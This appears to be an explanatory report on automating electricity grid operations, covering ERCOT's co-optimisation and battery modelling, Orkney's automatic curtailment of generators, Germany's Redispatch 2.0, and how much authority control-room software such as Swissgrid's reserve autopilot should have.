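| | Reserve stays on A | Reserve moves to B |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from A | 70 MW | 100 MW |
| Energy from B | 50 MW | 20 MW |
| Reserve | 30 MW on A | 30 MW on B |
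| Cost an hour | $3,900 | $3,000 |

Moving the reserve saves $900 an hour, and the grid still holds 30 MW.

If demand rises to 180 MW, the two units can't supply it and also hold 30 MW in reserve. Under the old arrangement, only 170 MW was available for energy, so the dispatch software would have been 10 MW short until an operator released some reserve. This is the artificial shortage that the monitor complained about. The new software can reduce the reserve to 20 MW by itself. If the value of the next megawatt of reserve on the demand curve is $200, the reserve price is $200 and the energy price is $250, because another megawatt of energy costs $50 to produce at B and uses up reserve worth $200. The release of reserve, which an operator used to decide, now depends on the $200 value that people chose in advance.

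### Modelling a battery as one device

ERCOT used to model each battery as two resources, a generator that discharged and a customer that charged, each with its own prices. It now models the battery as one device whose output ranges from charging at full power to discharging at full power. The change matters more as the fleet grows, and Texas had 18,795 MW of batteries by March 2026.

The software also tracks a battery's state of charge, which is the amount of energy it holds. Suppose a 100 MW battery holds 50 MWh and discharges at 60 MW for five minutes. Ignoring losses, it has 45 MWh left. Its power rating leaves 40 MW for reserve, and it has enough energy to sustain that for an hour. If the reserve product requires four hours of output, the battery can offer only about 11 MW.

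After the change, batteries took a larger share of contingency reserve. Their share of non-spinning reserve fell slightly, while that of coal and gas power stations rose. Collins (2026), in *Commercial Markets Update*, describes the units that gained in non-spinning reserve as able to run for longer. One would expect this pattern from a limit on duration.

The software optimises one five-minute interval at a time. It does not work out whether a battery should save its energy for the evening, so owners have to reflect the value of waiting in their offers.

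### Trials, launch and faults

ERCOT first ran the software without letting it control anything, then tested it on the live grid for a few hours at a time. In the final test, on 30 October 2025, the software managed the real-time market for two hours. *Real-Time Co-optimization Update* (Mereness, 2025) reports that frequency control improved and ERCOT found no new problems.

In the first 48 hours after launch, the software obtained at least the planned amount of reserve in every interval, and the grid recovered normally after two generating units failed. Operators still had to intervene on the afternoon of 6 December, when wind and solar output fell below forecast and ERCOT deployed 1,415 MW of non-spinning reserve for an hour and a half. This reserve came from units that were off, so reallocating reserve among running units could not have replaced it.

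By then, ERCOT had identified five violations of its market rules. It also found that the optimiser was not finding the best solution for dispatch and prices in some intervals, and worked with its software supplier to change the optimiser's settings.

| Dates | Fault | ERCOT's response |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 December 2025 | Some trades of reserve obligations did not reach the settlement system | Fixed the software but could not recalculate prices |
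| 6 December 2025 | A day-ahead error affected battery prices | Fixed the software and corrected prices |
| 1–7 February 2026 | The day-ahead market used an old network model for some limits | Could not recalculate prices |
| 1 February–1 March 2026 | Real-time price controls used old fuel costs for a few units | Could not recalculate prices |

The first two rows come from an earlier February presentation, Collins (2026), in *Commercial Markets Update*. The February faults may have been unrelated to co-optimisation, but they show a practical difficulty with automated markets, because ERCOT could not correct prices after losing the inputs needed to recalculate them. ERCOT's June board agenda lists a further price correction, after the dispatch software miscalculated some generators' output schedules.

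The day-ahead calculation has also run late. In June 2026, ERCOT (2026) issued nine notices postponing the results because the software was taking too long to solve.

### Results in the first year

The software often moves reserve. If a unit wins 100 MW of reserve a day ahead and holds only 60 MW in real time, ERCOT counts 40 MW as reallocated. ERCOT reports that regulation is reallocated most often, and that real-time reallocation resolved some day-ahead shortages of regulation and responsive reserve. The frequency of reallocation doesn't show how much money each move saves.

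Real-time reserve prices stayed near zero in the first month, according to Modo Energy's *ME BESS ERCOT December 2025* (2026). Yes Energy, a market data company, compared day-ahead reserve prices over six months, leaving out January's winter storm, and found them generally lower than before the launch, except for non-spinning reserve.

That exception may come from the shape of a demand curve. In *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) Report*, McDonald (2026) found that the market was buying more non-spinning reserve than planned and still paying a shortage price for it. The curve assigns value to reserve beyond the planned quantity, so the software keeps buying. McDonald, who directs the monitoring of ERCOT, recommended ending the curve at the planned quantity until ERCOT could redesign it. ERCOT describes the extra purchases as economic.

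ERCOT's strongest early result was a drop in forced commitments, its orders for power stations to start outside the market. Two-thirds of the hours it ordered in December came before the launch on the 5th, and it ordered none in February, the first month without any in over two years. The study ERCOT uses to decide on these orders can now move reserve between units before adding another power station. Companies also improved the data they submit.

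Forced commitments returned in the summer. The monthly reports allow a rough comparison.

| | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced commitments | 116 | 73 |
| Total hours | 806 | 456 |
| Hours attributed only to system-wide capacity | 14 | 213 |
| Peak demand | 79,918 MW | 82,772 MW |

The total fell from September to June even though peak demand was higher in June. But 648 of the September hours were attributed solely to one network limit, which accounted for hardly any of June's hours, while hours ordered for system-wide capacity rose sharply. June's 456 hours were also within the range of annual totals from 2017 to 2020, which was 202 to 613. The software probably helped, but the drop after the launch exaggerates its lasting effect.

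The evidence on congestion is also mixed. Fewer network limits affected dispatch in December and January than in November, but the cost of congestion in December was the highest since April 2025. The cost fell in February, which ERCOT attributes to mild weather and ample supply.

### Software, weather and new capacity

Low prices in 2026 are weak evidence for co-optimisation because shortages had almost disappeared before it began. Until the launch, ERCOT added a payment to the energy price when reserves were low (McDonald, 2026, *Overview of 2025 State of the Market Report for ERCOT*).

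| Year | Hours with a shortage payment | Average over all hours, per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 612 | $7.46 |
| 2022 | 1,458 | $6.94 |
| 2023 | 773 | $1.27 |
| 2024 | 161 | $0.25 |
| 2025 | 57 | $0.02 |

Quickly available capacity averaged about 5,000 MW from 2016 to 2022 and over 11,000 MW in 2025. McDonald attributes most of the increase to solar farms and batteries. Shortage pricing has been minimal since the launch, as one would expect even without the new software.

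For six weeks from late July 2026, average weekly peaks in demand were above the record set in 2023, according to *ERCOT load continues to reach record highs* (DiGangi, 2026). Prices stayed low and stable, which *Despite Record Summer Demand, Solar, Storage Kept ERCOT Prices Low* (Wamsted and Feaster, 2026) attributes to the growth of solar and batteries. Co-optimisation may have helped the grid use those batteries better, but the price record can't separate that effect from the effect of the added solar and batteries.

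ERCOT's *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B)* (2025) cites a study that estimated energy cost savings of $2.5 billion to $6.4 billion a year, while ERCOT's launch announcement (2025) mentions more than $1 billion. Electricity in the ERCOT market cost $34 per megawatt-hour in 2024, or about $16 billion for roughly 460 million megawatt-hours, so the study's estimate is about a sixth to two-fifths of a year's energy cost. Savings that large are unlikely when capacity is plentiful, because moving reserve is worth most when the grid is short of capacity.

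ERCOT's 2026 presentations report benefits but do not include a measured annual saving. ERCOT or the monitor could calculate one by rerunning the same five-minute intervals with reserve fixed as it was before the change, keeping weather, demand and available capacity the same.

### What people still decide

Operators now make fewer live decisions about releasing reserve, while the settings chosen beforehand matter more.

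| Decision | Who makes it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Planned quantity of each reserve | ERCOT's staff and board | Yearly, with amounts that vary by hour |
| Demand curves, price caps, default offers and required durations | ERCOT, market participants and the regulator | Months or years ahead |
| Starting extra power stations | Control room operators | Hours ahead |
| Deploying non-spinning reserve from units that are off | Control room operators | Around half an hour ahead |
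| Manual overrides and emergency disconnection of customers | Control room operators | As events unfold |

Battery data complicates decisions about starting power stations. Owners submit plans showing how much energy their batteries will hold in the coming hours. If the plans understate this energy, the commitment study can project a shortage that won't happen, and an operator may start a gas power station unnecessarily. Collins (2026), in *Preliminary Response to IMM 2025 State of the Markets Report*, agrees with the monitor that these figures have affected forced commitments.

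The demand curves were a political choice as well as a technical one. A former chair of the regulator wanted them to "replicate the pricing outcomes" of the old shortage payment. The monitor objected that the curves tend to underprice contingency and non-spinning reserve during shortages, according to a filing with the Public Utility Commission of Texas. Together with McDonald's finding about surplus reserve, this suggests that the price of non-spinning reserve could be too high during surpluses and too low during shortages.

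ERCOT and the monitor disagree most about how much reserve to hold. Since the winter storm of February 2021, ERCOT has aimed to keep large reserves at all times. The monitor's *Comments on ERCOT's 2026 AS Methodology* (2025) compares ERCOT's method of setting the quantity with an alternative. ERCOT plans to avoid even a "watch", an early stage of alert. It allows for forecast errors over six hours and assumes batteries must last four hours. Under the monitor's alternative, ERCOT would plan only to avoid cutting off customers and would use one hour for both figures.

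McDonald argues that ERCOT's targets are far above the level where extra reserve stops making disconnections less likely, and that the excess holds down the prices that should attract new power stations. ERCOT replies that the amount of quickly available capacity is no longer a good measure of risk, because wind and solar output varies and batteries run down. McDonald answers that shortages would have become more common if those risks were substantial, but they have become rarer. The recent record is good evidence about ordinary days, but a few years with plentiful reserves aren't enough to establish how much reserve Texas would need in another storm like the one in 2021.

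## Automatic curtailment of small generators

Software on the Scottish islands of Orkney has been turning down generators without a person's approval since 2009, long before Texas gave its dispatch software authority over reserve in 2025. The method is called active network management. British distribution companies, which run the local networks, use it to connect more generators than their lines could carry if every site ran at full output.

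### How the loop works

Sensors measure the flow at a bottleneck, such as a cable or a transformer, and send the readings to a controller. The distribution company sets a "trim threshold" a little below the equipment's limit. When the flow exceeds this threshold, the controller sends lower output limits to the generators behind the bottleneck, in an order fixed by their connection agreements. It lowers the limits further if the flow is still too high, and raises them once the flow has fallen far enough.

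Suppose a cable can export 28 MW from an area, the trim threshold is 26 MW, and the controller releases generators only when the flow is below 24 MW. Three wind farms could together produce 40 MW and local customers use 4 MW, so 36 MW would flow through the cable. The controller has to remove 10 MW to bring the flow down to the trim threshold.

| Wind farm | Year connected | Available | Last in, first out | Proportional sharing |
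|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2010 | 20 MW | 20 MW | 15 MW |
| B | 2014 | 12 MW | 10 MW | 9 MW |
| C | 2018 | 8 MW | 0 MW | 6 MW |
| Total | | 40 MW | 30 MW | 30 MW |

Under last in, first out, the controller cuts the newest wind farm to zero before it starts cutting the next newest. If local demand then rises to 9 MW, the flow drops to 21 MW and the controller can release 3 MW. B gets its missing 2 MW back first, and C gets the remaining 1 MW. This brings the flow to 24 MW. The gap between 24 and 26 MW stops the controller from repeatedly cutting and releasing the same wind farm.

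Each generator stores a safe output to use when communications fail, as home solar inverters in Australia do. If A's safe output is 20 MW and B's and C's are 3 MW each, the flow can't exceed 26 MW even if local demand falls to zero. The drawback is that a broken radio link can waste wind power even when the cable has spare capacity.

The choice of order matters most to investors. Suppose a fourth wind farm, D, connects with 10 MW available, so the controller has to remove 20 MW instead of 10. Under last in, first out, D loses all its output and the other three are no worse off. Under proportional sharing, every farm loses 40 per cent of its output instead of 25, and A's loss rises from 5 to 8 MW because of a connection its owner could not control. Banks can lend more easily against a fixed place in the queue than against a share that shrinks with each new connection. SSEN, which distributes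 electricity in northern Scotland, says in *Active network management* that it allocates capacity by the date each customer accepted a connection. Irish operators share island-wide curtailment in proportion to output, but a person starts the process.

Last in, first out can waste energy when generators affect the bottleneck differently. If only half of C's output flows through the cable, shutting it down removes 8 MW of wind power but relieves the cable by only 4 MW. Some schemes therefore take account of each generator's contribution to the bottleneck, which makes better use of the network but makes curtailment harder for owners to predict.

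### Orkney

Two 33-kilovolt cables connect Orkney to the Scottish mainland. By 2009, the islands' network had no room for more generation, so SSEN built Britain's first active network management scheme. SSEN's *Orkney Connection Options* (2023) says the scheme let it connect another 21.8 MW of renewable generation. *SSE Networks achieves 25 MW of additional hosting capacity*, from the software's supplier, Smarter Grid Solutions, gives a larger figure of 39 MW across 24 generators and says the scheme avoided about £30 million of reinforcement.

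The scheme was itself full by 2012, and SSEN stopped accepting anything larger than a small domestic installation. Current±'s *Britain's first smart grid to open to connection applications again* reports that SSEN later developed the software further and reopened applications. Orkney generates well over 100 per cent of the electricity it needs, but SSEN Transmission's *Spotlight Orkney* says severe grid constraints still keep clean power from reaching the mainland. A planned 220 MW link, which Ofgem conditionally approved in 2019, would relieve these constraints far more than any change to the controller.

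Networks' *Smart Energy in Orkney* describes "high levels" of curtailment that make existing turbines less profitable. If the 21.8 MW would produce 40 per cent of its maximum over a year without curtailment, and the controller withholds a fifth of that, owners lose about 15,000 MWh a year, worth £1.1 million at £70 per megawatt-hour. Their losses would take 28 years to reach the £30 million that new cables would have cost. On those assumptions the scheme was a good bargain overall, but turbine owners lost income while electricity customers avoided paying for the cables.

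SSEN has also reduced one cause of unnecessary curtailment. It announced that Orkney generators could keep exporting during some network faults, when they would usually have been stopped (SSEN, 2018).

### Schemes across Britain

SSEN (2017) reported that most British distribution companies had begun to offer connections of this kind. Their results are much harder to establish than their adoption. National Grid Electricity Distribution, which serves the Midlands, south-west England and south Wales, ran a joint project with the national system operator in 2022 and 2023. Their consultants wanted to calculate what curtailment cost generators, but Syed and Emhemed (2023) report in *ANM* that past curtailment levels were unavailable and that even each generator's place in the queue was hard to obtain.

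The companies have since improved the information they give customers. National Grid DSO's *FY2026 Strategic Roadmap* (2026) lists new online tools that let customers estimate their curtailment. These estimates help a developer decide whether to build, but they can't replace a record of how much energy each scheme withheld and whether the curtailment was necessary.

A change in the rules may lead to better records of curtailment. Owners who connected under the older agreements receive no compensation, however often the controller reduces their output. Those who connect under the rules that took effect in April 2023 have an annual cap on curtailment caused by the distribution network. The company has to pay for any curtailment above the cap, so it has to keep track of how much occurs.

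### Why nobody approves each cut

Distribution companies automated curtailment mainly because of the number of decisions involved, with speed as a secondary benefit. An overloaded cable usually takes minutes to overheat, so a person could often curtail generators in time. But someone would have to watch every bottleneck day and night and repeat the same calculation each time the wind changed.

The task also suits closed-loop authority unusually well. The controller only has to keep one quantity below one threshold, and it follows a set order that requires no judgement. Owners accept the arrangement by contract because they would often otherwise wait years for a new line. If communications fail, the generators move to an output that engineers have already checked. SSEN's control room can still switch off the whole Orkney scheme or one zone of it. A public page shows the status of each zone,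 including possible communication problems at generator sites.

A mistake by a single scheme does limited harm. If the Orkney controller wrongly shut down all 21.8 MW, Britain would lose only about 1 per cent as much generation as in the largest single failure its planners allow for. The risk grows with the number of schemes, because many of them could share the same faulty software, and a safe output chosen to protect a local cable might be the wrong one for national frequency.

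### When local and national instructions clash

The local controller keeps a cable within its limit and has no information about why the flow changed. NESO may therefore pay for a change in output that the controller cancels.

In the earlier example, the flow through the cable is 26 MW after the controller has cut B and C. Suppose NESO now instructs a battery in the same area to export 5 MW because the country is short of power. The flow rises to 31 MW, so the controller cuts B by another 5 MW, and the country gets no extra power from the 5 MW NESO has paid for.

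An instruction to reduce output can fail in the opposite way. Syed and Emhemed describe a simulation in which the controller had already curtailed several generators when the national operator instructed a unit outside the scheme to reduce its output from 20 MW to 11 MW. The controller detected spare capacity at the bottleneck and released three of the curtailed generators, which offset part of the reduction. When the instruction ended, the unit returned to its previous output, the flow exceeded the threshold again, and the controller cut all three generators.

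Such clashes become more likely as both kinds of control spread. National Grid expected active network management to cover more constraints while small units gained wider access to the Balancing Mechanism. WSP's *Optimal Coordination of Active Network Management Schemes with Balancing Services Markets* (2020) listed parallel instructions as one of five promising remedies. The national operator would instruct the generator and notify the local scheme at the same time, so that the scheme's controller would leave the freed capacity unused. Two other options on a later shortlist required much more accurate curtailment forecasts than anyone could then produce.

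The joint project built and tested the parallel method, which it called "hold mode". The hold starts automatically. While an instruction lasts, the controller keeps the combined output of its generators at or below the level when the hold began. If one generator stops, the next in the queue can still use its share of that total.

In one test, the national operator reduced two units from 20 and 21 MW to 15 MW each, a cut of 11 MW. Hold mode preserved most of the cut, but about 4 MW was lost because the units had begun to ramp down before the hold started. Starting the hold earlier would fix this, provided the local scheme has data on how quickly each unit changes output.

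The evidence is encouraging but limited. The project ran 20 scenarios on test data instead of a live network, and had to revise its first version, which caused extra curtailment. It didn't test instructions to increase output, so the battery example above remains unsolved, and it didn't cover a complete failure of communications. The benefit of about £70 million a year is only a projection, and it leaves open who compensates a wind farm when the controller limits its output even though the local cable has room.

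Much of the remaining work is mundane, including two problems that a more capable optimiser would not help solve. The national and local operators use different identifiers for the same generators, so someone has to maintain a list that matches them. The project also sent its messages through a rarely used part of an existing control-room protocol, and many control systems may not support that part.

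### Small units that NESO can't see

A clash is easier to prevent when NESO knows that a small unit exists and what it is doing. NESO's *DER/CER Visibility and Access Roadmap Strategy Report* (2026) counts 44.1 GW of registered capacity on distribution networks in February 2026 at sites of at least 50 kW. Around three-quarters of small assets share no operational data with NESO and take no part in its markets. Below 50 kW, even the records of which units exist are poor. Distribution companies told the UK government that fewer than half of small-scale assets were registered with them.

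These units can supply most of Britain's electricity for short periods. On 25 May 2025, weather-dependent generation outside the Balancing Mechanism met 56 per cent of British demand. That summer, demand on the transmission network fell to a record low of 12,912 MW, according to NESO. On such days, NESO needs to reduce generation but can't instruct most of the small generators to cut their output. It also holds more reserve to cover the forecast errors these generators cause, which adds to balancing costs.

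NESO's plan runs to 2030 and starts with better data on where each asset is, what it is producing, how the local network is configured, what its owner has sold and what it delivered. For homes, NESO expects to use combined figures from suppliers and other companies that manage many devices, since live readings from every rooftop would be excessive. It also wants more small units in the Balancing Mechanism.

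Two of the measures deal directly with conflicting instructions. The first phase of the plan includes reports that warn NESO and distribution companies of possible conflicts. The industry also has to decide on "primacy rules", which determine whose instruction takes priority. When a cable is at its limit, that local limit has to take priority, because exceeding it could damage equipment or cut off customers. A primacy rule is therefore useful mainly for ensuring that NESO learns in time that the unit is unavailable and chooses another one elsewhere.

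NESO cites an estimate that full visibility and access could save consumers up to £292 million a year. It compares this with about £100 million of investment in its own technology and an older industry estimate of £25 million to £42 million for monitoring units above 1 MW. The comparison favours going ahead, but NESO made it before choosing the solutions, and other companies will also have costs. The Energy Networks Association's *ENA response to NESO DER CER Visibility and Access Roadmap consultation* (2026) confirms that distribution companies support the aim. Many respondents wanted local companies to do more of the coordination, and NESO has not yet settled on a model.

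### Germany's attempt to plan curtailment from 100 kW

Germany tried to avoid the British problem by including small generators in national planning from the start. Since 1 October 2021, the law has required its network operators to balance the energy they remove when they curtail renewables. The rules, known as Redispatch 2.0, cover generators and storage of 100 kW or more.

*Beschluss Az. BK6-23-241* (2026), a ruling by the German energy regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, requires generator owners to send technical details, planning data and notices of unavailability to the operator of the network they connect to. Network operators must exchange this information and can combine many small units into a cluster for the operator above them to use. To change a unit's output, an operator either asks the company that schedules it or sends a signal to equipment at the site, and the site's controls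 make the change. The operator must then credit the missing energy to the trader who had sold it and arrange replacement power elsewhere.

Crediting the right amount proved very difficult. Suppose a network operator forecasts that a wind farm will produce 8 MW, limits it to 3 MW for an hour, and credits the trader with the 5 MWh difference. But the trader had expected only 6 MW and sold that amount, so it has 2 MWh too many. If the same error occurs at 1,000 wind farms, the country has an unplanned surplus of 2,000 MW for that hour.

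The regulator reports that, during pilot projects on distribution networks, differences between forecast and actual lost energy repeatedly caused large imbalances, some of which endangered the system's stability. New problems kept appearing, automation remained low and staff relied on many workarounds. The transmission operators ended the pilots on 1 August 2023. The process now works as intended for units connected directly to the transmission network.

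On distribution networks, traders have gone back to replacing the missing energy themselves, and the network operator reimburses the cost. A law of December 2025 makes this the general rule until the end of 2031. On 7 May 2026, the regulator ruled that distribution operators may take over the balancing sooner for units whose owners supply good enough schedules, and ordered the industry to design uniform electronic processes. From 2032, network operators are due to handle all of it, more than ten years after the original start date.

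Congestion has been moving towards the distribution networks, according to figures in Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026) and *Congestion management in Q1 2026* (2026).

| | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All congestion measures | 30,318 GWh | 30,319 GWh | 8,248 GWh |
| Total cost | €2.95 billion | €3.07 billion | €0.78 billion |
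| Renewable energy curtailed | 9,389 GWh | 9,379 GWh | 2,215 GWh |
| Share of that caused by distribution networks | 26% | 35% | 34% |

The first row adds together reductions, increases and cross-border trades, so it is much larger than the energy lost. Germany curtailed 3.5 per cent of its renewable electricity in 2025 and paid the owners about €433 million, or €46 per megawatt-hour. Keeping and running reserve power stations accounted for nearly half of the total cost.

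About a third of renewable curtailment, the part caused by distribution networks, still falls outside the balancing that network operators were meant to perform. This part rose from 2,400 GWh in 2024 to about 3,300 GWh in 2025. These volumes don't show how much of the curtailment process is automatic, because a site can respond to a signal automatically while staff still correct the accounts by hand.

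*BNE* (2026) reports that an association of German energy companies still saw major shortcomings in October, after the May ruling. *Redispatch-Verfahren in Deutschland* (2026) reports that the regulator was planning a further ruling. The regulator expects network operators to need units below 100 kW more often, but it has left them out of the compulsory process because many owners can't do the scheduling and data work it requires.

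## How much authority to give the software

Frequency relays, Orkney's curtailment controller and the dispatch software in Texas and Australia all act without a person approving each step. The dispute is about work that many control rooms still do by hand, such as calling on reserve, choosing which power stations to start and switching lines. Switzerland has already automated some of this work.

### What operators, vendors and critics want

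Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission network, has let software activate most of its reserve since 2025. In *Optimizer Autopilot*, Swissgrid argues mainly that the complexity "exceeds the human analysis capacity", and adds that staff have hardly any time for analysis on busy days.

Hitachi Energy (2026), which sells control software, argues that "only a digitalized and automated grid can keep pace". Moulin (2026), writing for the company in *Power control*, points to rising demand, more variable power flows and growing volumes of data. Hitachi Energy also counts software that acts with an operator's guidance as automation, so its position is compatible with almost any division of authority between operators and software.

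ERCOT's dispatch software already acts by itself, but the company describes a smaller role for machine learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), it says these tools can help operators decide faster by giving them insights and recommendations. The Smith Institute, a British mathematics consultancy that works for NESO, wants operators to be able to challenge and override results, because they have information about the situation that a model lacks (*Explainability, uncertainty and keeping humans in the loop*). AEMO's staff likewise asked for AI that supports their judgement.

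Other specialists concentrate on forecasts, networks and markets. In Graber's *More control energy on account of the solar boom* (2025), Bastian Schwark, Swissgrid's head of market operations, says that precise forecasts and better market design could reduce balancing costs. Woodhouse (2026), in *System Security in the Era of Renewables and Balancing*, attributes Britain's high costs largely to congested lines and stability limits, and notes that Britain doesn't co-optimise energy and reserve centrally. In July 2025, NESO described its own forecasts as single figures that needed "significant human input and intervention". An engineer given only a forecast of 38,000 MW can't tell whether to prepare for an error of 300 MW or 1,500 MW.

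These specialists aren't opposed to automation. Schwark's employer runs the Swiss autopilot, and Woodhouse's firm, AFRY, is a partner in NESO's Volta programme. But if a forecast is 1,000 MW too low, automatic dispatch will only carry out the wrong plan faster.

### A ladder of authority

"Human control" can describe very different arrangements.

| Level | What the software does | If nobody responds | Example |
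|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Shows information | Nothing happens | NESO's live display of skipped units |
| Recommend | Suggests an action for a person to carry out | Nothing happens | NESO's planned scheduling adviser |
| Act after approval | Prepares an action and sends it when a person agrees | Nothing happens | Bulk dispatch in Britain |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces an action and sends it after a set time | The action goes ahead | A batch that goes out after 60 seconds |
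| Act and report | Acts immediately and records what it did | The action has already happened | Swissgrid's autopilot |

A sophisticated AI system can have very little authority. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs studies in a control room's existing programs and briefs the operator on the results. The agent does a lot of work by itself but ranks near the bottom of the authority ladder.

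The biggest step is from approval to veto, because the software then acts even if the operator is too busy to respond. If software proposes shutting down a power station, it should probably wait for an answer. If frequency is low and the software has found 300 MW of available batteries, waiting could be more dangerous than acting. One program can also work at several levels, for example by sending changes of up to 100 MW itself and asking for approval for larger ones.

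### Two hundred instructions in 60 seconds

When it launched bulk dispatch, National Grid ESO (2023) said engineers could send hundreds of instructions "at the press of a single button". If the software proposed raising output by 1,000 MW through 200 instructions of 5 MW each, an engineer with 60 seconds to approve them would have an average of 0.3 seconds for each.

An engineer with one minute to check 200 instructions has 0.3 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 15 seconds, the engineer can check only four. Even if ten of the 200 instructions are wrong, a random sample of four has only a 19 per cent chance of including a wrong one.

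The engineer can still check the batch as a whole. A minute is enough to see whether the grid needs 1,000 MW, how much of the increase is behind each constraint and whether the cost looks normal. Suppose a line tripped two minutes ago and the software is still using the old limit. Each instruction looks reasonable on its own, but an engineer who knows about the line can see that a 200 MW increase is too much for that area and reject the batch.

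Approval stops being a check when the engineer has no practical way to refuse. If the alternative is to send 200 instructions by hand, which takes 50 minutes, almost anyone would approve. The engineer would have a real choice if they could instead call on two large power stations with 500 MW each to spare. Approval also means little if the engineer sees only the data the software used, or has approved so many good batches that pressing the button has become a habit.

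Managers could measure how well engineers check the software's work by putting faulty batches into training exercises and counting how many the engineers reject. If engineers approve nearly all of them, the software in effect has closed-loop authority, whatever its official description.

In 2024 Bukhsh presented the optimiser behind bulk dispatch to Utility Week as an answer to battery owners who suspected engineers of favouring large power stations: "We have taken out that human element."

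### Do speed and volume require closed loops?

Batching lets an engineer approve many instructions at once, but each review still takes time. If a review takes a minute and a new batch arrives every five minutes, reviewing takes a fifth of the engineer's time. If a batch arrives every minute, reviewing takes all of it, and approval becomes impractical. The case for sending instructions automatically therefore depends more on how often the plan changes than on how many units are in it.

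Anything that happens within seconds needs closed-loop control, but that control mostly belongs in devices. In May 2026, NERC published a guideline on data centres and other large customers. It had observed sudden drops in their demand and rapid oscillations that leave operators little or no room to respond, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Reliability Guideline Signals Expanded Focus on Reliability Effects from Large Load* (2026). The guideline is addressed to the customers and their equipment manufacturers as well as to grid companies, which makes sense because the fastest controls are at the customers' sites.

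The difficult cases, such as replacing frequency response after several power stations fail together, take about a minute. An engineer could approve a batch of units for these cases in advance, such as 600 MW of batteries that start automatically if frequency stays below 49.6 Hz for ten seconds. British intertrips already work on this principle. The engineer chooses the units without time pressure, but has to keep updating the batch as batteries run down and constraints change.

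### The Swiss autopilot

Swissgrid's software is the best evidence on closed-loop authority in a control room, because it runs on a live grid. It uses machine learning to predict how far Switzerland's supply and demand will be out of balance. An optimiser then chooses among three kinds of reserve. The two slower kinds are cheaper on average, but Swissgrid has to call on them in advance. The third, automatic reserve, corrects whatever imbalance remains.

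Suppose Switzerland will be short of 200 MWh, slower reserve costs €100 per megawatt-hour and automatic reserve costs €250.

| Predicted shortage | Slower reserve | Automatic reserve | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 MWh | 120 MWh | 80 MWh | €32,000 |
| 180 MWh | 180 MWh | 20 MWh | €23,000 |
| 230 MWh | 230 MWh | 30 MWh in the opposite direction | €23,000 |

The last row assumes that Swissgrid earns nothing for the surplus. Swissgrid calls such a reversal a counter-activation. Predicting 30 MWh too much costs no more here than predicting 20 MWh too little, even though the counter-activation looks like a mistake.

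The software began as an advisory tool in May 2024, and operators were sceptical. Steiner reports one objection in *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*: "why should a machine suddenly be able to do it better?" Operators hardly used the tool, partly because it took so much time. Swissgrid brought in interns to help them use it, then turned it into an autopilot between January and May 2025. Operators now monitor the grid and regularly review what the software has done.

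By November 2025, the software was carrying out 96 per cent of reserve activations, according to Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025).

| | Operators | Autopilot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the predicted imbalance | 81 MW | 51 MW | −37% |
| Projected cost a year | €256 million | €198 million | −23% |

The autopilot used 26 per cent more of the slower reserve and 28 per cent less automatic reserve. Counter-activations rose by about 10 per cent.

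These results are impressive, but the software probably doesn't account for all of them. Swiss companies were also improving their solar forecasts, and the country's largest imbalance fell from 1,400 MW in the first half of 2024 to 959 MW a year later. Activations of automatic reserve fell by 22 per cent between the first ten months of 2024 and the same period in 2025, which Swissgrid (2026) attributes only partly to the software. In its annual report, Swissgrid puts the savings so far at tens of millions of francs, which is at least consistent with the projection.

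The comparison also combines better predictions with automatic action. Operators who had the same predictions and could approve each action with one click might have achieved much of the saving. Swissgrid could test this by running the software that way for a few weeks. Swissgrid's experience shows that an advisory tool can fail because it gives busy people another task.

### Conditions missing from the data

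Switzerland changed how it prices imbalances on 1 January 2026. The old rules penalised companies for imbalances in either direction, but the new ones reward a company whose imbalance helps offset the country's. Companies therefore have a reason to react to the same shortages as the autopilot.

Suppose the software predicts a shortage of 300 MW and activates 300 MW of reserve. Companies notice the shortage too and produce an extra 120 MW. Switzerland now has a surplus of 120 MW, and the software has to reverse part of its action.

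Swissgrid expected this. Its model used two years of data, all collected under the old rules, so it could not predict how the companies would behave. A model trained on recent data would do better when companies reacted but worse the rest of the time. Swissgrid proposed combining the two, with a third model setting the weight of each. It also planned dashboards and joint training to help operators spot problems.

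That was a favourable case because Swissgrid knew the date of the change in advance, whereas an unfamiliar inverter fault comes without warning. Seong Choi (2026), an engineer at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, lists extreme events that an AI system has never trained on among the main obstacles to using AI in control rooms. Choi adds that training data is scarce because confidentiality agreements restrict access to grid data.

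A low average error can hide these failures. If nine predictions are wrong by 20 MW and the tenth by 330 MW, the average error is 51 MW, the same as the autopilot's. Before giving software more authority, an operator needs to know its largest errors and what was happening when they occurred.

Operators and software both make mistakes in unfamiliar conditions, but an operator who doubts a reading can telephone the power station, while the software has only the inputs its designers connected. VSL, the Dutch national measurement institute, found that one-off verification is not enough for AI on electricity grids, and is developing tests that also cover uncertainty and the quality of input data.

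### Tests on simulated grids

Most AI systems built to control transmission networks have done so only in simulation. RTE, the French transmission operator, has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network, in which programs control a simulated grid in five-minute steps. They can switch lines, rearrange connections at substations and change generators' output. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, which can overload others and end the run in a blackout. The programs score points for keeping the grid running and keeping costs low.

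The European research project AI4REALNET uses the same simulator, Grid2Op. The project considers three levels of authority: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report for the year to September 2025, describes 12 test scenarios and 62 measures for power grids, railways and air traffic control. Some tests use a second program to simulate cyberattacks and equipment failures.

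One AI agent that learned by imitating good decisions outperformed agents that learned by trial and error. This result helps in choosing a training method, but it is weak evidence for letting an agent control a real network, where measurements may be wrong, equipment may not respond and the model may not match the grid.

AI4REALNET's researchers are turning their work into an open-source assistant called AINETUS. LF Energy, the foundation that hosts it, says the assistant will give operators explainable recommendations for rerouting power and for redispatch. This would give the assistant much less authority than the agents have in the simulator.

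A French company, La Javaness, is developing another assistant from a prototype it made for a 2023 competition run by RTE and the Paris region (*The Evolution of Grid Operations*). This assistant also learns from expert operators' decisions. Imitating operators should produce advice they recognise as sensible, but the software may also copy their bad habits. For example, a program trained on British dispatch decisions from early 2024 would have learned to pass over batteries.

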